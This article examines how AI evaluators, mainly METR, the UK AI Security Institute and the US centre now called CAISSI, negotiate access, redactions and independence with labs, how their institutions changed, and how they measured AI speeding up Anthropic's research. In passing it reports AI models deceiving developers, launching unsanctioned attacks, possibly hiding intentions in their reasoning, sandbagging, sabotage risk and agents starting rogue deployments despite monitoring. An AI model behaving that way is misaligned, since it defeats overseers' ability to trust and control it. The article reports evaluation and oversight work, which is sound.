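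Those terms no longer apply. By 2025 METR was publishing its own reports on unreleased models, although labs could review them first. In a comment on the discussion site LessWrong, Lucas Sato of METR listed what it had removed from its August 2025 report on GPT-5: some long extracts from the model's reasoning, some background on an interim report METR had given OpenAI, and details of an "assurance checklist", a set of assumptions that METR asks a developer to confirm. He said the removals did not affect METR's conclusions or tone.

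In October 2025 Anthropic went further and asked METR to publicly judge the redactions in its report arguing that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR compared the redacted and unredacted versions. It considered what sort of material Anthropic had removed, whether the company's stated reasons were good, whether the redactions balanced Anthropic's interests fairly against the public's, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements with the report. METR found the redactions fairly small and reasonable. They covered technical matters such as how Anthropic filtered its training data, and Anthropic had marked each one in the text.

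This gives readers some assurance about material they can't see. It also improved the public report. On METR's advice, Anthropic told readers that it had given METR an estimate of how much more "effective compute" went into Opus 4 than into an earlier model. Effective compute accounts for better training methods as well as extra computing power. The estimate stayed secret, though, and METR couldn't directly verify it.

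METR's questions also led Anthropic to correct itself. The company first said that training had put negligible pressure on the models' chain of thought. Such pressure can teach a model to hide its intentions. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR disclosed that an earlier draft of its review listed 23 problems and the published version listed 12. The number fell partly because Anthropic had dealt with some of them. Private criticism like this improves a company's report, but the public sees fewer of the problems the evaluator found.

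METR published its checklist for Anthropic without the company's answers. It had hoped to compare those answers with what employees said in private interviews, but had interviewed only one person by the time it published. In its November 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR did publish a summary of OpenAI's assurances, including one that the company hadn't artificially suppressed relevant abilities in the model. The summary tells readers more, but METR assumed the assurances were true without independently verifying them. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve the whole post.

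### How METR produced the Frontier Risk Report

METR changed this arrangement for its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to internal models and confidential information, and METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose. METR combined those facts with public evidence in a single report on the industry. The report runs to more than 300 pages, according to Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR on the agreements.

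The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft one week before the planned publication date and told them it was only giving notice. It made small corrections and added some information in response to their comments. METR therefore decided the report's main conclusion, which was that the companies' AI agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but not one that would be very hard to stop.

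METR has much more control over the conclusions it publishes than over the facts. Suppose it learned that a company's monitoring system had missed 30 of 100 test attacks. The company could keep that number secret, but it couldn't stop METR from publishing its judgement that the monitoring was weak. Readers would then get the judgement without the best evidence for it.

METR disclosed several limits on this independence, including that any company could leave silently before it approved the release of its information. The public report names four participants. There is no evidence that a fifth started and dropped out, but a reader couldn't tell if one had. A company with an alarming private report would have the most reason to leave, so a silent exit could make the industry look safer than it is.

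Companies could also redact their non-public information or have METR present it anonymously. METR noted a redaction only if it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admits was a subjective judgement. It says that some interesting details supporting its main claims were removed without a note. At the top of the report, METR says that no other redacted information was important to its conclusions. This helps readers who trust METR's judgement, but it is much less useful to those who want to weigh the evidence themselves and might reach a different conclusion.

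METR explained these terms in a footnote to the report's executive summary. In a June progress report for its supporters, METR described the Frontier Risk Report as more rigorous than any earlier independent study of catastrophic AI risks, but didn't mention the silent exit. The claim may well be true, since few outsiders have had comparable access, but a donor who read only the progress report would have overestimated METR's freedom.

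METR has since obtained a clearer right to disclose redactions. It used this right in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) to report that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

### How the need for access can shape a report

A lab can influence a report without censoring it. METR says it depends on strong working relationships with companies, and that this affected the pilot's design and smaller decisions. It was one reason METR offered the silent exit. METR also set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies.

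Any careful author would leave out a weak claim that added little, so the omission is a concern only if METR would have kept an equally weak claim that made a company look good. If METR applied a stricter standard to criticism than to praise, its report could favour the companies even though every sentence in it was accurate. The lack of comparisons also means that a legislator or customer who wants to put pressure on the lab with the worst monitoring can't find out which lab that is.

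METR intended from the start to repeat the exercise later in 2026, and a company that disliked the first report could have refused to take part in the second. A reader who commented on METR's summary argued that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. A company that refused would normally face questions about what it was hiding, but the silent exit removed most of that pressure during the pilot because nobody outside would know that the company had left.

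METR defends the pilot by saying it gave METR more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than its earlier work with labs. It stands by its conclusions, and it wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose. The defence is reasonable for a first attempt. If METR had insisted on stricter terms, some companies might have refused, and the public would have learned less about them. The defence will be weaker if later assessments keep the same terms.

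METR can be critical of a lab even when the lab has the power to block publication. In May 2026 it published *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (METR, 2026). That section of Anthropic's February report argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from the company's models automating research. METR agreed about the risk but said the report didn't adequately support this conclusion. According to the review, Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it neither did so nor redacted anything. METR says it wants to move towards agreements that let companies redact information but not veto publication.

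Progress towards such agreements has been uneven. About five weeks after the Frontier Risk Report, METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had again required approval of the whole post. METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the company would check only for confidential information, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

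| METR's work | The lab's power over publication | What happened, according to METR |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of GPT-4 and Claude, 2023 | METR had no right to disclose its findings outside the labs | OpenAI described the GPT-4 test in its system card |
| Review of Anthropic's sabotage report, October 2025 | Anthropic reviewed the text before publication | Anthropic made no changes |
| Review of Anthropic's report on automated research, May 2026 | Anthropic could redact information or veto the review | Anthropic did neither |
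| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Companies could redact their own information or leave silently, but not veto the report | Companies removed some supporting details |
| Evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | OpenAI had to approve the post | METR didn't change its conclusions or tone |

The last column is reassuring, but it covers only work that METR published. If a lab had vetoed a report, METR might not have been free to mention it. An evaluator that expects objections may also soften its draft before the lab sees it. METR says that OpenAI's review of the GPT-5.6 Sol post led to no changes that METR considered problematic. That is good evidence about the review, but it can't show whether METR would have written a harsher post if it hadn't expected a lab to review it.

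Readers also have to look up the terms of each evaluation. METR lists both the 2023 pilots and the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation simply as partnerships, so a reader has to find METR's note on independence in the report itself to learn what a lab could veto.

METR's confidentiality policy also limits what its staff can say between reports. Any comment on a lab must rest only on public information. A researcher can point out that a lab's safety framework lacks something METR recommends, but outside official communication should avoid sweeping statements, such as that no lab is close to a particular ability. Labs would be unlikely to share secrets without some rule like this, but it prevents some of the best-informed people outside the labs from using much of what they know in public debate.

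### What governments publish and withhold

AISI and the US centre can do much of their work without telling the public anything. They can report a fault to the developer so it can be fixed, or warn officials so they can prepare. AISI still publishes some findings that could embarrass a lab. Its September 2026 results on GPT-6 Astra described unsanctioned attacks and deception by OpenAI's flagship model, although AISI depends on OpenAI's cooperation to test such models before release.

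AISI's department can presumably hold back a report that the researchers want to publish, and an outsider would struggle to find out whether this had ever happened. METR's notes on independence are a useful comparison, because readers of an AISI report also need to know whether the developer or a government official could have changed it.

The US centre's remit to lead unclassified evaluations doesn't oblige it to publish them. An unclassified result may still contain a company's trade secrets, which American freedom-of-information law exempts from disclosure. In describing the centre, NIST doesn't mention a duty to publish results or say who approves reports. The public is even less likely to see details of the centre's work with developers in classified settings.

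The centre's assessment of GLM-5.2 is relatively easy to check. Anyone can download the model and rerun the public benchmarks with the settings Z.ai recommends, which the centre also used. But outsiders can't rerun PortBench, the private test that cast the most doubt on Z.ai's claim about its model's coding, and the centre couldn't let everyone check that result without making the test less useful.

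The centre published the GLM-5.2 assessment nine days after finishing it, and had needed nothing from Z.ai that the company might want to keep secret. Its work with American labs is much harder to follow. The total number of evaluations it announced in May 2026 doesn't show what the centre found or whether any developer changed a model as a result.

The public may therefore learn more from the centre about the faults of a Chinese model than about those of an unreleased American one. This difference doesn't have to be deliberate, because the centre has to protect the secrets that American labs share with it. But it does suit the centre, which also has to oppose foreign regulation of American technology.

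Governments have a good reason to withhold some results. Details of which questions about a dangerous virus a model answers correctly could help someone make a weapon. But an institute could usually publish the model's name, the test date and a general verdict without revealing such details. The White House didn't even release the measures in its voluntary framework for testing hacking abilities, so if a lab announced that its model had passed, outsiders wouldn't know what the test measured.

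People can sometimes use the law to get information from a government, but they can't do this in the same way with METR or a lab. Even legal action can be of limited use, as the administration still withheld key documents despite the Protect Democracy Project's lawsuit over that framework. Britain's freedom-of-information law covers AISI's department, but it has exemptions for national security and commercial interests. Requests also take time, and labs replace models quickly, so few people may still use the model a document concerns by the time it is released.

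### What labs write about themselves

A lab doesn't normally need anyone's permission to publish a system card or risk report. Its staff run the tests and write up the results, and its executives can decide what to leave out. The executives also have the most to lose from an alarming result, which could delay a release or drive away customers.

System cards sometimes include outsiders' results as well. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 had a section on METR's evaluation, and Sato acknowledged that this section identified the version METR had tested more clearly than METR's own post did. Readers who want an evaluator's full argument still need the evaluator's own report, if there is one.

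Once a model is public, outsiders can rerun a lab's tests on public benchmarks, but labs increasingly rely on private evidence that outsiders can't reproduce. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic had to show that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate research. Most of the company's tests had become too easy to settle the question, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its supporting software. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", which covered any probability below 50%.

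Five employees initially chose another answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant and then reported that none of the participants believed the model had reached the threshold. When METR asked about this, it learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The system card had disclosed the five initial answers, but an ordinary reader couldn't have discovered that a direct answer was missing, because the evidence was in Anthropic's private records. METR published one review of the original report and another that accounted for the corrections it expected Anthropic to make, so readers can see what METR achieved by asking.

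A lab may also show an outsider what it has removed from its public report. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, including five passages missing from the public version (METR, 2026).

Labs sometimes correct their own mistakes. A dated changelog entry at the front of Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 corrects the company's description of the model's training on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles. The company had said it used only the public training puzzles, but it had also used public test puzzles. Anthropic said the mistake didn't invalidate the reported scores, because they came from a separate set it hadn't trained on.

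Anthropic made a more serious admission in August 2026, when it disclosed that its classifiers, the automatic filters that look for dangerous requests, had an eleven-month gap it had previously failed to notice. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on cybersecurity, the gap also led the company to revise an earlier judgement about chemical and biological risks.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz took some comfort from that report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he says he would have expected mistakes at least as bad, but wouldn't have expected the company to disclose them all. His favourable view presumes that Anthropic isn't silently omitting the worst ones. That is more plausible for a lab that volunteers embarrassing facts than for one that reports only successes, but readers can't check it, because a list of admitted faults doesn't show how many others the company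 knows about.

A lab can also mislead without saying anything false. In the public version of the same report, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain, giving a central estimate just below two and adding that it was plausible the true figure was higher. The public statement matched the company's best estimate but left out how close that estimate was to two. METR had read the private version, so at least one outsider could notice the difference.

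## What happens when a government or a company changes course?

Since 2023, METR, AISI and the US centre have each changed their name at least once, and labs have rewritten their safety policies and broken up safety teams. The US centre's experience shows that a new name may make little difference to an evaluator's work, and that an evaluator can lose much of its influence while keeping the same official duties.

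### The US centre's first new name

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI created the AI Safety Institute, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*. President Trump repealed the order when he returned to office, but the institute stayed open. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations".

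The administration may have decided to drop the word "safety" late. Days earlier, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) had reported a planned name that kept the word, and a draft press release that left the institute's responsibilities largely unchanged. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* judged the new body's main role to be "more or less the same" as the old one's. CAISI stayed inside NIST and would still test models, help industry write voluntary standards and sign voluntary agreements with developers.

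FedScoop was right about the testing, but the centre's new tasks also included protecting American technology from foreign regulation. The United States had helped lead the first joint test by the network of government institutes in 2024, but took no part in the third, published a month after the renaming. It probably began withdrawing from international work earlier, since the institute was already absent from the Paris AI summit in February 2025.

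Some of the institute's senior staff stayed. The leadership team announced in 2024 in NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* included Elizabeth Kelly as director and Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, where METR began, as head of AI safety. Kelly left in February 2025 and later joined Anthropic. Christiano was still head of AI safety in July 2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

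The institute's relationships with other agencies and with labs also survived. It had set up a taskforce called TRAINS, which brought together experts from the defence, energy and homeland security departments and elsewhere to test models for national security risks. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* says the taskforce has continued to expand under CAISI. The 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continued, although the centre renegotiated them.

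### From CAISI to CAISSI

Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* reports that Trump ordered federal agencies in late September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" wherever the law allowed. The order led to the centre's second new name. By 12 October, press reports were calling it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

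Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems that far exceed human abilities. The order uses the term much more broadly, for now covering the same technologies that federal law already defines as artificial intelligence, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. Officials had 60 days to develop a possible new definition. Unless they narrow the definition, the centre can keep testing the same models.

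NIST's list of the centre's tasks in November 2026 is almost identical to the list from June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The earlier list twice named NIST's Information Technology Laboratory as a partner in work on standards. The new one mentions only NIST staff and organisations, which may reflect a reorganisation but doesn't add or remove a task.

| | AI Safety Institute to CAISI, June 2025 | CAISI to CAISSI, autumn 2026 |
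|---|---|---|
| Name | Lost "safety" | Gained "super intelligence" |
| Remit | Kept testing and voluntary standards; gained the task of opposing foreign regulation | Same six tasks |
| Leadership | Founding director had already left | Still no permanent director |
| Staff | Head of AI safety stayed | White House planned to take three senior officials |
| Agreements | Those with OpenAI and Anthropic continued, with later changes | Voluntary agreements stayed in the remit |

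### How the centre lost influence

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, as the centre's director, but he lasted only four days. The department said it decided to "move in a different direction" while Burns was still being onboarded, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). The Washington Post reported that he was asked to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Anthropic was then in a dispute with the administration.

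Both accounts could be true, because the department didn't explain in its statement why it wanted a different direction. If the Post is right, the centre lost a director with recent experience of frontier models because of a quarrel between the government and one lab. Any rule against hiring from labs in dispute with the government would also reduce the already small number of candidates.

His replacement, Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary, although the department had announced Fall in April as "the next Director". NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, and the department expected to name a successor within weeks, according to Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026). The centre still had no permanent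 director in November, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

The centre kept testing models through these changes, but other agencies took on some of the most sensitive work. On 2 June Trump ordered the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director would decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. These details come from a letter by the Republican senator Ted Budd, which his office published in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026).

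Budd wrote because officials had reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its findings. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, described this as a pause while the administration carried out the June order, amid growing concern that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Budd agreed that the government needed to protect its systems, but argued that publishing test results helped other researchers and made American businesses aware of flaws in Chinese models.

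The centre published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July, so the pause wasn't absolute. But the news section of its page still featured that assessment in late November, and the Associated Press said that month that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Concern about helping attackers could justify withholding parts of a report, but it is a weaker reason for withholding whole assessments, especially as the centre published a detailed one on GLM-5.2's cyber abilities.

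The centre also seems to have had little say in the government's biggest decision about a model that year, the temporary block on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June. Transformer reports that the centre appears to have tested the model days before it went offline, and that Fall was briefed on its abilities. But the decision came out of a struggle among White House officials, cabinet members and business leaders, and the test results apparently had little influence. In July the White House left the centre out of Gold Eagle, a new scheme to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*.

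In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to a report by The Information relayed in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. They would answer to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, whom Lutnick had invited about six months earlier to help manage the centre. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

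Critics fear officials could soften or suppress findings to please the industry, while supporters hope the move will bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen. The centre had little influence from inside Commerce, and the president's advisers are more likely to listen to people who work beside them. But the centre's staff would then find it harder to publish a result showing the president had made a mistake.

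### What changed at the UK institute

The UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said its work "won't change", but also spoke of a "renewed focus" on people who would use AI against Britain and its allies. Jennings-Trace, in *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity*, interpreted the change as narrowing the institute's scope. Security covers dangers such as cyberattacks, fraud and chemical weapons, while safety had also included misinformation from chatbots and the wider effects of AI on society. The government said in its announcement that the institute would not focus on freedom of speech.

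Since then, AISI has kept more of its old agenda than its new name suggests. It still studies how AI can influence people and how society can become more resilient. It launched the Alignment Project five months after the renaming, and has since tested whether models sabotage research or deceive developers.

The examples of research on AISI's website don't include misinformation or bias in chatbots' answers. That fits the change in focus, but it doesn't prove that AISI has stopped all such work, because the examples don't cover everything it tests.

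AISI's funding doesn't suggest a retreat either. AISI now reports funding of £66 million a year. The taskforce it grew out of received an initial £100 million in 2023, but that wasn't an annual budget, so the two figures can't be compared directly.

AISI's leadership has been steadier than the US centre's, although Adam Beaumont, appointed in September 2025, is only interim director. The government's relationship with the labs may have changed more. When it renamed the institute, the government also agreed a partnership with Anthropic that included exploring how AI could improve public services. AISI therefore tests the models of a company that other parts of government hope to work with.

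### Could a minister close an institute?

Neither institute has its own law to protect it. The US centre's duties are "not currently codified", as Transformer puts it, so they depend on the administration's decisions. NIST has broader legal responsibilities for AI standards and research, which presumably helped the centre survive the repeal of Biden's order, but those responsibilities don't require NIST to have a separate testing centre.

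A commerce secretary could therefore probably close the centre, or merge it with another part of NIST, without new legislation, though he might have to notify the congressional committees that oversee spending. The funding Congress approved for 2026 offers little protection, because Congress set no minimum for the centre. Transformer says the centre also has a $10 million loan from the federal Technology Modernization Fund, spread over two years. This temporarily raises its resources to about $15 million a year.

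In Britain, AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no separate legal existence, so the technology secretary could reorganise or close it without new legislation. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the government would legislate to make the institute an independent public body and to make the labs' voluntary testing agreements binding. The bill had not appeared by September 2026.

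In the United States, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has proposed writing the centre into law through the AI Security and Innovation Act. The House Science Committee advanced the bill on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer reports that the bill would raise the centre's authorised funding to $20 million and commission a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST. Some lawmakers wanted more money, but a House rule prevented them from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. A broader draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would have authorised $100 million.

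None of the bills in that broader package that cleared the Science Committee had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Obernolte hoped to combine the package into one bill eligible for a vote in December. Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January will lapse. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), so a new bill would start under different committee chairs.

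A law would make the centre harder to close, and Transformer argues that this stability could help it attract staff. But the centre's troubles in 2026 all happened while it was open. A law that only created the centre and listed its tasks wouldn't stop the White House from removing a director, blocking a report or ignoring a test result. To prevent such interference, Congress would have to protect the director's job, require publication or give the centre's findings some legal effect.

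Political support can protect an institute even without a law. The US centre outlasted the president who created it, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. Labs have reasons to want a competent government tester, particularly one that can handle classified information and opposes burdensome regulation abroad.

### Safety teams are exposed too

A lab can close a safety team even more easily than a minister can close an institute. In July 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. It promised the team, over four years, a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, led the team.

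Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it, moving its remaining members to other groups. Leike said publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that the team never received the computing power it had been promised.

OpenAI still had evaluators after Superalignment ended, because Superalignment was mainly a research team and the separate Preparedness team continued to test for dangerous abilities. But a public promise of resources had given Superalignment little protection when the company's priorities changed. Some of the expertise moved elsewhere. Leike joined Anthropic. OpenAI broke up another team, AGI Readiness, later in 2024, and its leader, Miles Brundage, went on to found AVERI.

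Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that pledge. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

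Anthropic defends the change by arguing that stopping alone could leave less careful companies in the lead without making the world safer. The argument is serious, especially if rivals are only months behind. But commercial pressure is also greatest when rivals are close, so the new policy removes the promise when a company is most tempted to ignore a danger.

The change also affects what an in-house evaluator can achieve. Under the old policy, a team that found inadequate safeguards could cite a public promise and say the company had to stop. Under the new one, the team may also have to persuade executives that stopping makes competitive sense, which safety tests don't measure.

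The same revision gave outsiders something in return by making published risk reports central to the policy. METR has since criticised the evidence in one of these reports, which would have been harder if Anthropic had published only test scores. A lab can still stop without a binding pledge. OpenAI paused training and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026, though its executives were free to decide otherwise.

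### Do nonprofits provide continuity?

A nonprofit doesn't have to change direction after an election, and no lab executive can dissolve it. METR could hire a researcher from Anthropic without White House approval. Its record since 2023 partly supports the idea that nonprofits can provide continuity.

METR has focused mainly on loss of control since it was a project called ARC Evals. It tested GPT-4 before release in 2023 and was still evaluating new OpenAI models in 2026, although OpenAI had dissolved two safety teams and revised its safety framework in between. METR also worked with Anthropic throughout this period, first on Claude and later on its risk reports. It has therefore built up several years of knowledge about both companies, regardless of changes to their own teams.

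METR's methods have been less constant. It has moved from testing individual models towards reviewing whole companies, and it couldn't produce a robust time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol. An evaluator has to change its tests as models improve, but this makes it harder to compare a model from 2026 with one from 2023.

METR is in less immediate danger of running out of money than it was. The roughly $71 million in commitments it announced in August 2026 would last nearly three years even if METR spent three times as much each year as it did in 2024. But it has not necessarily received all of that money, and it will eventually have to persuade donors again. A few large donors could stop giving at the same time, for example if a fall in technology shares reduced their wealth.

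Staff losses could do damage sooner, because METR's team is small and its confidentiality rules make each departure harder to cover. If two people know how a lab monitors its agents and one leaves to join a lab, METR has to get access for a colleague from another project before that person can take over.

Apollo Research has become a for-profit company, so nonprofit status isn't necessarily permanent either, and METR's stability is limited evidence about nonprofits in general. Apollo's customers may see little difference in the tests, but a donor who supported it because it was a charity would have to reconsider. AISI, a government institute, has kept much of its research agenda through a change of name and focus, which makes the US centre's instability a poor guide to government institutes in general.

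METR's greatest weakness is still its dependence on the labs for access. The labs' chief executives have promoted outside evaluation, but their companies can limit what evaluators see or stop using them, according to the Associated Press story that La Nación ran in full as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. No large lab is publicly known to have cut METR off completely, so its record doesn't show how well it would cope. If cut off, METR could still test public models and publish research, but it would lose the private information about internal AI agents that much of its recent work depends on.

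## Do the three reach different conclusions about the same systems?

Much of the private information labs give METR is about how they use AI to build better AI. METR and Anthropic have both tried to measure how much this speeds up Anthropic's research, so their reports show how a nonprofit and an in-house team judge the same company. AISI's tests of the models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra allow similar comparisons with a government institute.

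### Anthropic's February case

Anthropic argued in February 2026 that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research. METR agreed in its May review, but said it would probably have rejected this conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. By then METR also had evidence from its own tests of Opus 4.6 and from the months since the model's release, in which nobody had publicly reported it automating research in an important field.

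Anthropic's main evidence was its survey of 16 employees. METR criticised the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options. "Unlikely" covered anything below 50%, so an employee who saw a 45% chance that the model could replace a junior researcher would have given the same answer as one who saw a 1% chance. METR's earlier research had also shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

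METR objected that Anthropic had asked only whether AI could take over research from people. AI that merely helps people could still speed research up a great deal, and dangerous abilities would then arrive sooner. A better survey wouldn't have answered this objection, because it concerned the argument itself. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which took account of Anthropic's planned corrections, contained no complaint about how the company presented its evidence, but METR still thought the argument missed this possibility.

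### Anthropic's later estimates

By August Anthropic was addressing the question METR had raised. In its new risk report, the company said that AI wrote a "large majority" of the code it merged and made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast as without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). In September the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and the card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7.

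Anthropic also began to measure AI's share of its R&D work with an R&D Automation Index, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where AI does it alone. At AL4 Claude "leads", meaning it can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Claude led 26% of the measured work in August, up from less than 1% in February. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but didn't reach full autonomy in any area.

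The index can't show how much faster research is going. If Claude leads the writing of an experiment's code but the experiment then waits two weeks for computers, the research may hardly speed up. AI could also make people much faster without leading any of the work.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's November report involved much more work than its May review. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of two or three full-time researchers working at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR mostly used to analyse the data.

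Two Anthropic researchers also met METR's staff frequently, collected data for them and commented on their analysis. METR believes these two know more than anyone else at Anthropic about measuring the acceleration. Their help probably saved METR from some basic mistakes, but it also meant that METR's understanding of the data came partly from the company under review. Anthropic withheld a few pieces of information it considered too sensitive and kept some topics out of the interviews.

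METR's main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index from the research organisation Epoch AI that puts models' results on many benchmarks onto one scale. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The estimate depends on how METR did the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that reasonable alternative analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR said this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

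METR's overall judgement also drew on evidence it couldn't publish. It thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The judgement covers only "well-specified" tasks, which a computer or another model can mark. Much useful work can't be marked this way, and progress on it may have sped up less.

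METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration as of October 2026, perhaps 80%. It thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

Progress can speed up for other reasons. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI progress and attributed it to reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. These models first appeared in 2024, within METR's comparison period, so their arrival doesn't explain why Anthropic sped up after October 2025. But another advance in training methods could have had a similar effect.

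METR also looked for anything likely to slow Anthropic down over the next year, such as a shortage of data or of computing power for experiments. It found no evidence of a serious obstacle, but it had little confidence in this finding because its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times as it learned more.

### Faster progress and AI's share of it

METR's figure of 1.9 measures Anthropic's progress against its own past progress, while Anthropic's August statement compared the speed of its research with how fast the same research would have gone without AI. A company whose progress doubled in a year could therefore truthfully report a figure well below two for the effect of AI that year.

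Suppose a lab's models gained 10 points a year until October 2025 and 20 points a year afterwards. To work out AI's contribution, an evaluator has to estimate how many points a year the models would have gained in the second period without AI. If the estimate is 12, AI accounts for eight of the ten extra points, which is METR's 80%, and has made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been.

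Without AI, the lab could also have slowed to 8 points, because the easiest discoveries had already been made. AI would then have made progress 2.5 times as fast, even though the pace only doubled from one period to the next. Nobody can observe how the year would have gone without AI, so the share attributed to AI is always less certain than the change in pace.

Ajeya Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why individual researchers' speed-up could be much larger than the company's. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.

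Cotra treats a model's ability as the product of training compute and the efficiency of training methods. If the two had been growing equally fast, and compute kept growing at its old rate, methods would have to improve three times as fast as before for overall progress to double. Cotra puts the figure at about 2.5 to 3 times, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because both the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

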